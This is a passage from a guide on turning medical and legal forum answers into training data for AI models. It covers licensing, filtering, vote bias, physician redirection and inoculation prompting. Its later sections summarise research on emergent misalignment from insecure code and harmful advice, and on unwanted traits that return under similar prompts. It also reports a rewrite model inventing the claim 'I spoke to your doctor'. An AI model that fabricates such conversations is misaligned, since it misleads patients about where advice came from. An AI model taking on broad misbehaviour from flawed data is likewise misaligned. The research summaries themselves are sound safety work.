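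Six physicians then answered 201 of the questions using medical references, and another physician reviewed their work. This took about 400 hours and cost about $26,000, or two hours and $129 per answer. The answers averaged 89 words, not much longer than the physicians' replies in ThReadMed-QA, so a good key doesn't have to be long. Other doctors split the answers into 892 statements that a model must include and 697 that are optional. Unlike a plain forum reply, these labels let a scorer distinguish a missing warning from a missing optional detail.

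Developers who can't afford to have a professional review every model answer can provisionally accept the answers that match the forum reply. They can send the mismatches to a professional, who judges the answer and the reply without knowing which is which. They should also check a random sample of the matches for errors that the model and the forum share.

If such an audit gives an estimate of r, a developer can turn the formula around. For a measured score m, the model's true accuracy is

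a = (m − (1 − r)c) ÷ (r − (1 − r)c)

With r = 0.80 and c = 0.25, a score of 65% corresponds to a true accuracy of 80%. The correction works only if the questions have clear right answers and the model's errors are independent of the forum's. Without an audit, the developer should report the score as agreement with the forum's professionals, not as accuracy.

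## Selecting and cleaning the answers

It makes sense to settle the rights to forum answers first, because they can rule out a whole site before anyone spends time cleaning its data. Review by professionals should come last, after software has removed what it can. Every step discards some good answers, so after each step someone should read 100 randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs from those it rejected.

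### Rights and privacy

The fact that r/AskDocs is public does not give developers permission to train a model on it. Stanford's page for its Human Preferences dataset, which consists of pairs of Reddit comments, summarises Reddit's terms as of March 2023. Under those terms, users owned what they wrote, and Reddit gave others a revocable licence to "copy and display" it. They could not transfer or sublicense that licence, so downloading the dataset does not give a developer Reddit's permission. The researchers who built the dataset had no written agreement with Reddit. Reddit tightened its terms later that year, so a developer should read the current ones or ask for a licence.

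Law Stack Exchange is easier to use. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) uses Stack Exchange data under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 3.0. Under this licence, anyone can reuse the data if they credit the writers and release adaptations under the same licence. A cleaned dataset would probably count as an adaptation.

Using forum posts raises privacy concerns as well as copyright ones. An ethics board exempted the MedRedFlag study from full review, but Sambara and colleagues still used invented examples in their paper, because the posters probably never meant their posts to appear in one. *MedRedQA* (Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) provides the ID numbers of the Reddit posts and comments alongside a link to the full dataset. If a developer publishes only the IDs, other researchers have to fetch the text from Reddit, and they won't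 get anything a poster has since deleted. But the dataset then shrinks over time, so two teams may test their models on different questions.

Software can find most email addresses and phone numbers, but it is easy to search for discussions of privacy instead of personal details. Sambara and colleagues removed 253 pairs for privacy-related content. Their search terms include "HIPAA" (the US health privacy law), "consent", "anonymous" and "confidential". A search for these terms would remove a question about a consent form for surgery but keep a post that gives the writer's name and town.

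Removing too much detail also does harm. A poster's age and medications can help identify someone, but the doctor's answer may depend on both. Developers can usually replace a town with its state or country without changing the advice. They should replace each answerer's name or username with a code rather than delete it, because they will need to know which answers have the same author.

### Verified answerers

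The next step is to keep only comments from verified answerers, which on r/AskDocs means filtering by flair. This removes most comments, including some dangerous ones. On another subreddit, r/Dermatology, users without credentials recommend homeopathic remedies and may wrongly tell someone with a suspicious mole that they don't need to see a doctor, according to *Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums*.

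There is some evidence that expertise matters more than a site's other features. Ameri, Keeling and Salehnejad (2020), in *You Get What You Pay for*, had two physicians from Britain's National Health Service rate 900 health answers from nine sites, including Quora, WebMD and Yahoo Answers. The answerer's expertise was the best predictor of quality, slightly ahead of payment. With only nine sites, though, it is hard to separate the effect of expertise from that of anything else the sites with experts shared.

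Filtering by flair will wrongly remove answers from professionals who never applied for it. A developer who keeps only physicians' answers will also lose those from pharmacists, who may give the best answers about drug interactions. Flair does not show that an answer is within the writer's speciality, so a dermatologist's reply about chest pain will pass the filter.

*Understanding Health-Related Discussions on Reddit* warns that a few accounts may heavily influence the medical advice on such forums. A developer can limit this by capping the number of answers from each account, though this loses good answers from the most active volunteers. Keeping all of an answerer's replies in either the training set or the test set also helps. *Expert Finding in Legal Community Question Answering* (2022) did this with expert lawyers on Avvo, so that a model could not score well just by recognising lawyers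 from the training set.

### Missing context and edited questions

The next answers to remove are those that depend on a photo, a link or an earlier comment. Sambara and colleagues searched both the questions and the replies in MedRedQA for signs of missing material. Of 50,991 pairs, they removed 10,771 that referred to images, 3,806 with signs of an edit or update, and 6,283 with too little text. Some pairs had more than one problem, and they removed 17,901 in total, including the privacy matches.

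A keyword search meant to remove posts with photos can also remove posts without them. As printed in the paper, the search term "photo" also matches "photophobia" (painful sensitivity to light), and "tiff", an image format, matches "stiff". The filter could therefore remove a post about photophobia and a stiff neck, two warning signs of meningitis. "Attached" also matches a post about a tick attached to someone's leg. The researchers checked the filtering by hand, which may have saved some of these posts, but a developer who copies the search terms without the checking would lose them. Matching only whole words would fix the errors with "photophobia" and "stiff", but not the one with "attached".

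MedRedQA does not record when posts were edited. If a poster adds "Edit: the test came back positive" after a doctor has replied, the reply looks careless. Removing every edited post also discards posts edited only to correct a typo or thank people for their help. It is better to use the original text or the edit times if the developer has them.

Threads can also drift from the original question. *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* left out roughly the 5% of threads with the most direct replies, because these "megathreads" tend not to be about one person. This filter would also remove an ordinary question that became popular.

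Sambara and colleagues used a language model to find replies that depend on something without naming it. They had it check for three signs: the doctor replies as if to an earlier message, corrects a belief the patient never expressed, or advises against something the patient never mentioned. The model may wrongly flag replies in which the doctor correctly inferred something the patient left out. For example, if a doctor tells someone with a tremor and poor sleep to stop drinking so much coffee, the model may flag the reply because the post did not mention coffee.

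### Boilerplate and very short answers

A simple way to find greetings, sign-offs and forum notices is to list every sentence that appears word for word in at least 20 answers and have a professional decide which to delete. The professional can delete "Hope this helps" but should keep "Go to the ER if you develop a fever", which may be just as common but is advice. "I can't diagnose this online" is harder to judge, because the doctor may write it out of habit or to explain why they want the person to have an examination.

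Deleting whole answers because of their tone risks losing the advice in them. In an example from *MedScore*, a reply to a question about gas begins "LOL cute question" and then answers it. A filter for jokes might discard the whole reply, even though only the opening needs to be removed.

Length is also a poor guide to a reply's value. Sambara and colleagues' ten-word minimum would remove the six-word reply "Go to the emergency room now," though it may be the most important one in the dataset. Developers could set aside very short replies that mention emergency care for a professional to review.

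### Date and place

Some answers were right when the professional wrote them but are wrong now. In 2020, a lawyer might have told a California tenant that a landlord could ask for two months' rent as a deposit on an unfurnished apartment. Since July 2024, most landlords there can ask for only one month's rent. Under the 2016 US guidelines, people in their sixties were to decide with their doctors whether to take daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. The 2022 guidelines recommend against starting it at that age.

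The best way to find outdated answers is to sort them all by topic and review the topics where rules or treatments change often. Drug doses, vaccines, screening, benefits and housing law would be sensible places to start. A single cut-off date would remove the outdated answers, but also much old advice that is still good, such as how to treat a sprained ankle.

Legal answers also need a stated location. Removing every question that doesn't name a state or country eliminates answers based on a guess about the law, but also general explanations, such as how to prepare for a small claims hearing. A professional can mark these explanations as general so that they are kept. For medical answers, location matters mainly when the reply names a medicine, an emergency number or a particular health service.

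### Rating a sample

After filtering, professionals should rate a random sample of the remaining answers. The study by Ameri and colleagues is a useful model. Each physician rated half of the answers plus a shared 10%, without knowing which site they came from. The intraclass correlation for the shared answers was 0.764, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Their scoring would work less well as a safety check because they averaged ratings for accuracy, completeness, relevance, objectivity, readability and the credibility of any source. An answer with the lowest possible score for accuracy and full marks for everything else would average more than 4 out of 5. A developer should therefore ask raters a separate question, such as "Could following this answer seriously harm the person who asked?" Raters should judge the advice by what the professional could have known from the post.

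Suppose the raters check 300 answers and find none unsafe. If a fraction p of the whole dataset is unsafe, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Using 5% as the cutoff, the upper limit on the unsafe rate is therefore about 1%, so a corpus of 50,000 could still contain about 500 unsafe answers. For clean samples of other sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

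| Answers rated | Unsafe answers found | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Unsafe answers in 50,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 500 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 800 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 50 |

These limits assume that the raters notice every unsafe answer. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit when they find none in a sample of 300 is about 1.2%, or more than 600 answers.

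A random sample also includes too few answers on small topics to measure their safety well. If 2% of the answers are about supplements, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if none of those six is unsafe, the true rate could still be 39%, which would mean nearly 400 unsafe answers among the 1,000 about supplements in the corpus. Developers should take extra samples from high-risk topics and report the results for each topic separately.

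Rating can also lead to good answers being removed, because professionals disagree. A second professional should check each answer the first calls unsafe, and a third can settle disagreements. Another option is to rank answers by their estimated influence on misbehaviour, as the EleutherAI researchers did with bad career advice, but this takes more work and gives different results for different models.

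### What votes measure

Forum votes are free and cover the whole dataset. A developer can use them to select answers, as MedRedQA does, or to make preference data.

A Reddit score is 1 plus the upvotes minus the downvotes, and voters need no qualifications. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only about 0.25% of daily visitors to Reddit vote on what they view, although its data did not measure this directly. A high score therefore shows that a small group of readers approved of an answer, perhaps because it was correct, but perhaps because it was kind, funny or confident.

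Earlier votes also affect later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik and colleagues randomly manipulated ratings on a social news site. Positive manipulation made other users 32% more likely to give a positive rating and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct negative manipulation. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* found that one random upvote on a Reddit post raised its final score on average, and one random downvote lowered it. An early vote from a friend could therefore help decide which of two similar replies counts as better.

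Answers near the top of a page get more attention. Stack Exchange puts higher-scoring answers first, as *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) describes, so an early lead tends to grow. Dev and colleagues tried to separate the effects of an answer's position, its early votes and its writer's reputation. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on outside factors that affect votes only through, for example, an answer's position. Compared with their results, ordinary regression underestimated the effect of the top position by a factor of up to 1.9 and that of a gold badge by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and it overestimated the effect of early votes. The method depends on assumptions that the data cannot fully test, but the results suggest that position and reputation matter more than earlier work had found.

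Answer scores, acceptance marks and writers' reputations have misled people into accepting insecure code, according to research cited in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025).

### How the Stanford dataset handles timing

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, including 7,219 pairs from r/AskDocs and 23,287 from r/legaladvice. It includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score came later, so that comments aren't rewarded just for arriving early.

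Suppose one reply appears at 9 a.m. and gets 40 points, and another appears at noon and gets 60. The noon reply scored higher even though it had less time to collect points, so the dataset marks it as preferred. If the scores were reversed, the 9 a.m. reply's lead might have come from its extra three hours, so the dataset would leave the pair out. One numbered rule on the dataset's page states this condition backwards, but the rest of the page, including the description of the data fields, makes the intended order clear.

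This rule corrects for the head start of early comments but introduces a new bias. If a physician posts an excellent answer within ten minutes, it can appear in the dataset only as the less preferred comment, when a later one outscores it. Late comments may also differ in style, for example by correcting or adding to earlier ones, and a model could learn to prefer that style. The rule also doesn't remove herding, because voters could still see the scores. Stanford acknowledges this on the dataset's page, and warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual and that the dataset is not meant for reducing harm.

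The missing credentials are a more serious problem for professional advice. The listed data fields do not include flair, so users of the dataset cannot tell whether the preferred r/AskDocs comment came from a layperson and the rejected one from a physician. The dataset also leaves out comments by moderators, including any physicians who help run the forum. Posts needed at least 10 points to qualify, so the dataset contains few questions that readers ignored.

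For training, the page also recommends shortening the post, but not the comments, until everything fits within 512 tokens. Developers should not do this with medical questions, because on r/AskDocs it could cut the patient's medications or the question itself from a complete post. The page's more useful suggestions include using only pairs in which one comment has at least twice the score of the other, and taking no more than five pairs from each post.

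### Whether votes track expert judgement

The evidence mostly comes from older general question sites, and it is discouraging. In *Quality and clarity of health information on Q&A sites*, registered nurses and library professionals rated 46% of health answers from Yahoo! Answers as poor. Only 60% of the answers that users had picked as best matched the health professionals' choice. How bad this is depends on how many answers each question had, since guessing would match half the time with two answers but only a fifth of the time with five.

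*Quality of health answers in social Q&A* compared ratings of 400 Yahoo! Answers replies. Nurses and librarians gave lower ratings than users did on most of the ten criteria, but the two professional groups did not differ significantly from each other. Because the librarians had no medical training, experience in judging information may explain part of the difference between professionals and users. Ameri and colleagues found no association between quality and features such as voting, but they compared sites with and without these features. Their result does not show whether higher-scoring answers are usually better than others on the same site.

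Laypeople also have trouble noticing medical errors. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated a language model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as answers from doctors on an online health platform. If readers cannot tell that an answer is inaccurate, their votes will not reveal it. Professionals gave low ratings to CounselChat's top-voted answers, which suggests that votes do not guarantee good therapy advice either.

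Other signals from the public have the same weakness. *Expert Finding in Legal Community Question Answering* identified 61 experts among 3,741 Avvo lawyers, mainly by how often askers had marked their answers as best. A lawyer whose answers are always right may still not qualify if those answers tell people that they have no case.

None of these studies compared votes with expert judgement of verified physicians' replies on r/AskDocs, where some voters are physicians themselves. A developer could test this cheaply by having two physicians read 200 pairs of physicians' replies, each pair from the same thread, and choose the better reply without seeing the scores. If they chose the higher-scoring reply 60% of the time, the true figure would probably lie between 53% and 67%, so votes would predict their choices only slightly better than a coin toss.

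Until someone has done this, votes are best used only to flag answers for review, after the answers have been filtered by credentials. A verified physician's reply with a negative score may contain a mistake that other physicians noticed, or something true that readers did not want to hear, so a professional should read it before anyone deletes it.

### MedRedFlag: selecting for a behaviour worth keeping

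Researchers can also select answers that do something valuable, such as redirecting a patient. Redirection means correcting a false assumption in a question and addressing the need behind it instead of answering the question as asked. MedRedFlag, which Sambara and colleagues released in January 2026, collects answers in which physicians do this. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red. She thinks it contains a splinter and asks how to remove the splinter. Because diabetes makes foot infections dangerous, she needs someone to examine the toe immediately, and instructions for removing a splinter could delay that.

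The word searches left 33,090 pairs. For each pair, the researchers had GPT-5 summarise the patient's question in one sentence, then summarise the question the physician had actually answered, and compare the two. This worked better than asking GPT-5 directly whether the reply was a redirection. A reply counted as a redirection only if the two questions differed, the physician rejected or replaced the patient's assumption, and the reply did not reasonably answer the original question. Jokes did not count, and neither did replies that only asked for more information or sent the patient elsewhere.

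GPT-5 flagged 1,415 pairs. The researchers removed 217 because the doctor seemed to be relying on missing context, and another 95 after further checks, mostly for signs of lost links or images. That left 1,103 pairs, containing 1,875 false assumptions. More than a fifth of the flagged pairs were unusable even after the earlier word searches. The proportion is probably lower in the rest of MedRedQA, because a doctor replying to an unseen comment looks much like one who is redirecting, so GPT-5 would be more likely to flag those pairs.

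Some of the 217 removed pairs may have been real redirections, which can look like answers with missing context. One sign of missing context was that the doctor corrected a belief the patient had not expressed, but patients often leave their false assumptions unstated. A developer who repeats the process should have a physician read the removed pairs.

#### How many redirections the search missed

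A physician on the team read 300 of the selected pairs and found 7 that did not belong. The physician also read 60 pairs that GPT-5 had not flagged and found one redirection. Sambara and colleagues call this a false negative rate of under 2%, but a false negative rate is the share of all redirections that the search missed, and 1 in 60 is the share of unflagged pairs that contain a redirection.

The search left about 32,000 pairs unflagged. If 1 in 60 of them contains a redirection, it missed about 530. About 1,077 of the 1,103 pairs it selected are genuine, so it found roughly two thirds of the redirections.

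A sample of 60 is too small to be confident of this. The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 0.04% to 8.9%, so the search could have missed between 13 and 2,800 redirections. Reading 600 unflagged pairs and finding 10 redirections would narrow that range to between about 250 and 1,000. The missed redirections matter little to someone who only wants good examples of redirection, but they matter more to someone who wants to know how often physicians redirect, or who plans to use the unflagged pairs as examples of questions that need no correction.

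#### What models do with the same questions

The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer corrected at least one false assumption, and whether it still accommodated one by giving advice that treated it as true. For the second check, physicians wrote a test for each question, such as whether the answer described how to remove a splinter. Physicians agreed with 93% of the judge's labels that they checked. In the last column, the models also received a list of the false assumptions that the physician had corrected.

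| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Accommodated one | Accommodated one despite having the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5's two figures add up to 161%, so at least 61 of its 100 answers did both. In the splinter example, GPT-5 warned that the toe could become infected quickly and then explained how to look for the splinter. Physicians also read ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected an assumption. In three of them, the correction made up at most 5% of the text.

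The list of false assumptions reduced the problem but did not remove it, so these models evidently needed more than the ability to spot a mistake. They also had to leave out the advice the patient had asked for, as the physicians' replies do. All five models have newer successors, so a developer should test the current model before assuming it has the same weakness.

The comparison is biased in the physicians' favor. A pair entered MedRedFlag only if the physician had not reasonably answered the original question, so their replies would do well on this test almost by definition. Another physician might have answered some of the same questions as asked. Sambara and colleagues suggest using MedRedQA to measure how often human professionals redirect. They also note that MedRedFlag does not test whether models redirect when they shouldn't, and that physicians can be wrong to doubt what a patient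 tells them.

#### Protecting redirection from other filters

Many common quality filters would remove these answers. A developer might have a language model check whether each reply answers the question, or keep only replies whose wording closely matches the post. The reply to the woman with the sore toe would fail both tests if it told her to go to hospital without mentioning splinters. Patients may also rate redirection poorly because they feel that the doctor has dismissed them.

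Redirections make up only about 3% of the 33,090 pairs, or perhaps 5% including the missed ones. A filter could delete nearly all of them without changing the dataset's average quality score much, so the developer might never notice. Running each filter on MedRedFlag first would reveal the problem. If a filter keeps 80% of ordinary pairs but only 30% of the redirections, the developer should change the filter or exempt redirections from it.

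Training only on MedRedFlag could teach a model to doubt every patient, because every question in it contains a false assumption. The redirections should stay mixed with questions that the physician answered as asked. A developer who includes extra copies of the redirections to strengthen the habit should also test the model on plenty of questions with sound assumptions, to check whether it has started correcting people who were right.

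## Rewriting, labelling and supplementing the data

Filtering can remove a bad answer, but it can't add the question a physician didn't ask or the warning a lawyer left out. Developers can correct some of these faults by rewriting the remaining answers, labelling them with their source, or adding data from elsewhere. Some of these corrections have good evidence behind them, while others rest on reasoning alone.

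### Rewriting under professional review

Forum answers can be right but curt, and a language model can rewrite thousands of them cheaply. The best evidence for this approach is Shi and colleagues' HealthCareMagic experiment, in which safer rewrites nearly doubled one model's share of safe answers. Epifano also found that correcting bad medical answers worked better than deleting them.

Rewriting replies can introduce false statements. For *MedScore*, a model rewrote physicians' Reddit replies in plainer, kinder language. About 7% of the claims in the rewrites failed a check against the original replies, or nearly one per answer. Some of these failures may be the checker's mistakes, but one rewritten answer includes the words "I spoke to your doctor", although the model had only read a reply on Reddit. A model trained on that sentence could learn to report conversations that never happened.

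The check also looks only for claims that the rewrite added. The researchers acknowledge that this method cannot measure what an answer leaves out, so a rewrite that dropped "go to the ER if you develop a fever" could still score 100%. Developers should also split the professional's reply into claims and check that each one appears in the rewrite.

No new diagnosis, treatment or legal claim may enter the data unless a professional in the same field approves it. A model can soften an answer's tone without approval, but it should only suggest a missing warning, because the warning is a new medical claim. Legal claims are easy to add by accident. If a lawyer wrote that landlords must return a deposit "by your state's deadline" and the model changes this to "within 30 days", the sentence looks clearer but is wrong in California.

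The main drawback is the time reviewers need. At three minutes per answer, 10,000 answers would take 500 hours, so it helps to start with the answers most likely to be harmful. Paulo and colleagues tested WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier, on an equal mix of good and bad advice. It scored a random bad answer as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time. However, the bad advice in that test was deliberate, and a tired doctor's mistake is much harder to spot. Reviewers can use a classifier like this to choose which answers to read first, but they should not rely on it to approve the rest.

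Rewriting can also make the professional's main point harder to find. Suppose a physician writes 24 words, eight of which tell the person to go to the emergency room. If a model expands the reply to 240 words and leaves the instruction unchanged, the instruction shrinks from a third of the text to about 3%. The reply would pass a check of individual claims because every claim is still there, but a frightened reader might miss the instruction. Some of GPT-5's corrections in the MedRedFlag test were similarly lost among other advice.

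To prevent this, developers can require the main instruction to come first and limit the rewrite to about twice the original length. They can also show laypeople a sample of the rewrites and ask what they would do next. These precautions are based on reasoning, since *MedScore* did not test whether readers still found the physician's point.

Developers should keep the original replies too. A rewritten answer is no longer a fair human baseline, because a model wrote part of it.

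### Teaching the model to ask first

Rewriting a single reply does not teach a model to ask for missing information. The simplest source of good questions is the forum itself, because commenters often ask for more details before anyone gives advice. Datasets such as MedRedQA, which keep one answer per post, leave out most of these questions.

Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, collected 24,263 follow-up questions from 17,425 r/AskDocs threads. Their method, ALFA, breaks the idea of a good question into six qualities, such as being clear, medically relevant and not leading. A language model rewrote a sample of the questions to make one version that was better on a single quality and one that was worse. This produced about 80,000 preference pairs.

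The researchers tested the trained models on 302 multiple-choice cases from the same forum. A language model played the patient, the trained model asked questions, and a separate part of the system chose the diagnosis.

| Training | Correct diagnoses, 3B model | Correct diagnoses, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the forum's own questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
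| ALFA's preference training | 87.8% | 88.1% |

For the larger model, the forum's own questions alone produced about four fifths of the total gain. This is some of the best evidence that forum threads contain more useful material than their short answers suggest. Anyone on the forum could have asked the questions, though, and the study's LLM judge rated those from verified experts more highly. Using only questions from verified answerers might help further, but would leave fewer of them.

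The test does not show whether the models stop asking questions at the right time. A model should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance before asking any questions, so the training data needs urgent cases in which the advice comes first.

When a thread has no follow-up questions, developers can have a model turn the post and reply into a conversation. In *SMILE*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to create 55,165 dialogues from PsyQA, a set of questions and answers from a Chinese mental health forum. *MoPHES* (2025), a mobile system for mental health support, uses a similar method but prompts the model for five short rounds of counselling.

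This is cheap, but the model has to invent whatever the poster never said. The *SMILE* prompt specifies at least ten exchanges with suitable emotional support, but doesn't tell the model to work out which facts the counsellor was missing. To check the results, Qiu and colleagues compared the dialogues with the original posts and found them close in meaning. That shows the conversations stayed on topic, but the counsellor may still ask only questions the post already answered.

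Kim and colleagues avoided much of this problem by starting from medical exam questions, which describe a case in full. GPT-3.5 played both the patient, who volunteered as little as possible, and the doctor, who had to ask for the rest. This produced about 4,800 conversations in which the patient's answers could come from the case description.

Developers could do the same with unusually detailed forum posts. In the earlier example of the woman with a sore calf, they could remove the flight and the contraceptive pill from her opening message and reveal each only when the model asks about it. The conversation would still use the poster's own facts and end with the physician's advice. Nobody appears to have tested this on forum data, and it works only for facts the poster included. If the physician's advice depended on something nobody wrote down, a professional would have to write new advice.

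### Labels for where an answer came from

A provenance label is text added to a training example to show where the answer came from and under what conditions it was given. For example, a label might read "verified physician, public forum, 2021, text only, one reply". A label for a legal answer should include the state or country. Adding the labels takes almost no work if the developer kept the flair and dates.

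The aim is for the model to connect forum habits with forum conditions instead of treating those habits as normal. An earlier example of this idea is *CTRL*, a 2019 language model trained on text labelled with codes for its domain. Users could choose a code to control what the model wrote.

Models can also learn which sources to rely on. In one experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), two fictional news sources described the same chatbots differently, and the fine-tuned model learned to follow the more reliable source, which was the one that other training examples agreed with more often. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tagged documents with random strings. In later training, models made more use of text with the tag that had marked useful documents.

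These results suggest that labelling an answer "unverified" is not enough. The model also needs evidence of what the label means, such as reviewed answers that agree with verified sources more often than with unverified ones.

Users won't type a label, so the model must also work without one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the web address of each document before its text, then left the addresses out for the last 10% of training. Developers could do the same with labels when fine-tuning, using their best reviewed answers for the unlabelled part.

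Training with labels can still make a model perform worse when a prompt has none. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars whose hidden structure a model could infer from enough text. Models trained with labels failed to infer this structure from a short prompt, while models trained without them succeeded. If the same happens with advice, a model trained on labelled data might do worse on a message like "chest hurts, normal?", which gives few clues about what kind of answer is needed.

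All of these experiments used general web text or artificial data. Labels do not seem to have been tested on professionals' forum answers, so the case for using them there is an extrapolation.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting goes further than labelling an answer's origin. The developer asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts, so that the model does not adopt it by default, and removes the request before anyone uses the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the technique at the same time, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

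Suppose a forum physician opened with a diagnosis, and the model gives that opening a 5% probability. The loss is 3.0, so training pushes the model strongly toward diagnosing at once. If the prompt includes the instruction "Give a diagnosis immediately and ask no questions", the probability might already be 80%. The loss is then only 0.2, so training changes the model little. Tan and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results, though they say the mechanism is only partly understood.

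They also showed that a developer can add an instruction to only part of a dataset, to keep the model from learning that part's behaviour. When half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish half came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in French once the instruction was removed. Developers could likewise add an instruction asking for a known fault to only the forum answers that have it.

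The test closest to forum advice used about 24,000 replies from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people argue against each other's opinions. Wichers and colleagues chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic, and trained a model on them with prompts asking for a mean or harassing response. Training with four of the five prompts reduced harassment more than adding a safety instruction when using the model. Persuasiveness rose slightly. The replies were not professional advice, and neither paper tests the technique on answers from doctors, therapists or lawyers.

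This takes only a sentence per example, but the developer has to know the fault in advance and describe it well. Small changes in wording can matter. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing prompts that strongly produce the unwanted behaviour in the model before it is trained, which worked fairly well as a guide.

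Adding a vague prompt to the training data is not enough to stop a model from learning to give wrong advice. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to bad training examples greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour that models learned from them, but the models still showed the narrow fault, such as writing insecure code. Similarly, such a prompt might stop training on wrong doses from making a model malicious, but the model might still recommend those doses.

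#### When the fault comes back

The typical failure is that the unwanted trait returns when a user's prompt resembles the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts of a similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, could bring the trait back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in place of an ordinary instruction. Every tested prompt containing the word increased misbehaviour, and negating the instruction often failed to prevent this.

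A medical chatbot trained with the instruction "Give a diagnosis immediately and ask no questions" might start diagnosing too quickly when its operator writes "Never give a diagnosis immediately". Dubiński and colleagues found less of this when the model itself had written the training answers. Forum answers lack that advantage because people wrote them.

Treating every answer the same way can also weaken habits the developer wants to keep. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied data in which most answers had both a good trait and a bad one. They paired the 5% of answers that had only the good trait with varied, ordinary prompts, and repeated these answers until they made up a quarter of the training data. They used the inoculation prompt on all the other answers.

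On average across six test setups, this reduced the bad trait and preserved more of the good one than using the inoculation prompt throughout. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three setups with harmful advice (extreme sports, finance and medicine). The experiment used constructed answers, with a clean and a flawed version for each question, so the two kinds were easier to separate than they would be on a forum.

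Forum data has a similar structure, because one reply can contain both sound medicine and a hasty diagnosis. A developer could have professionals review 5% of the answers and use ordinary prompts only for those. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found that treating a flawed answer as clean did much more harm than treating a clean one as flawed, so answers that reviewers are unsure about should get the inoculation prompt.

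### Mixing in other sources

If every answer comes from one forum, the model has no examples of anything else. Adding other sources can help, as long as the developer knows what each one contributes. Zhang and colleagues built HuatuoGPT, the Chinese medical model described earlier, from four kinds of data:

| | Single questions and answers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 69,768 | 25,986 |
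| ChatGPT | 61,400 | 68,888 |

The doctors' data was meant to teach the model to diagnose accurately and ask questions, while ChatGPT's was meant to teach it to explain things clearly and in detail. But the model fine-tuned on the mixture did not ask patients additional questions, even though a version trained on the doctors' data alone did. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned ChatGPT's style at the expense of the doctors'. ChatGPT supplied nearly three quarters of the conversations and writes longer answers, so its share of the words was probably even larger.

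HuatuoGPT's developers restored the questions with reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding its better answers. A language model scored the answers, partly by comparing them with real doctors' diagnoses. HuatuoGPT dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, but the problem is likely to recur whenever a small set of careful answers is mixed with a large set of fluent ones. Developers should count words as well as examples, and test for each habit separately after training on the mixed data.

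Mixing can also hide bad data without removing its effect, as with the poisonous fish recipes described earlier. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was 90% insecure code, 25.0% of its answers to prompts resembling that code were misaligned. With 20% insecure code, the figure was still 22.3%.

Real counselling sessions would provide the exchange between therapist and client, which is what CounselChat lacks most. ChatCounselor, a 2023 model for mental health support, was trained on 260 one-hour counselling interviews. These appear to be the source of EmoCare, the dataset that ChatGPT had reworded. Rewording protects clients and makes the text easier to use, but it may remove the brief reactions that encourage people to say more, like the volunteer's "3 years??" in the earlier example. Developers who can get such sessions should keep the original turns if the clients consent.

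Professionals can also write new answers for a fee. This is the best way to fill gaps, such as a state's housing law or posts whose original answer depended on a lost photo. For those posts, the professional answers from the text alone, so the advice is based only on what the model will be given. At the rate Manes and colleagues paid for K-QA, 1,000 answers would cost about $129,000.

That price helps explain why such answers form a tiny part of most training sets. Kim and colleagues used 633 expert answers from one collection and 689 from another, alongside about 112,000 answers from HealthCareMagic. Repeating the expert answers gives them more influence, but the model may pick up the style of the few people who wrote them.

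### Matching the questions people ask

A forum's mix of questions can differ from what users ask a chatbot. Developers can correct this by giving each topic a weight in training:

weight = topic's share of real use ÷ topic's share of the forum

Suppose questions about side effects make up 30% of forum posts but only 10% of what users ask. Answers to these questions then get a weight of 10 ÷ 30, or one third, so that the training data matches what users ask. All other questions make up 70% of posts and 90% of what users ask, so their answers get a weight of 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.29.

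Weighting a question doesn't change the answer the model learns to give, because the weight multiplies the whole loss on that question and leaves its lowest point in the same place. The model still learns to answer a question about side effects as the forum's professionals do.

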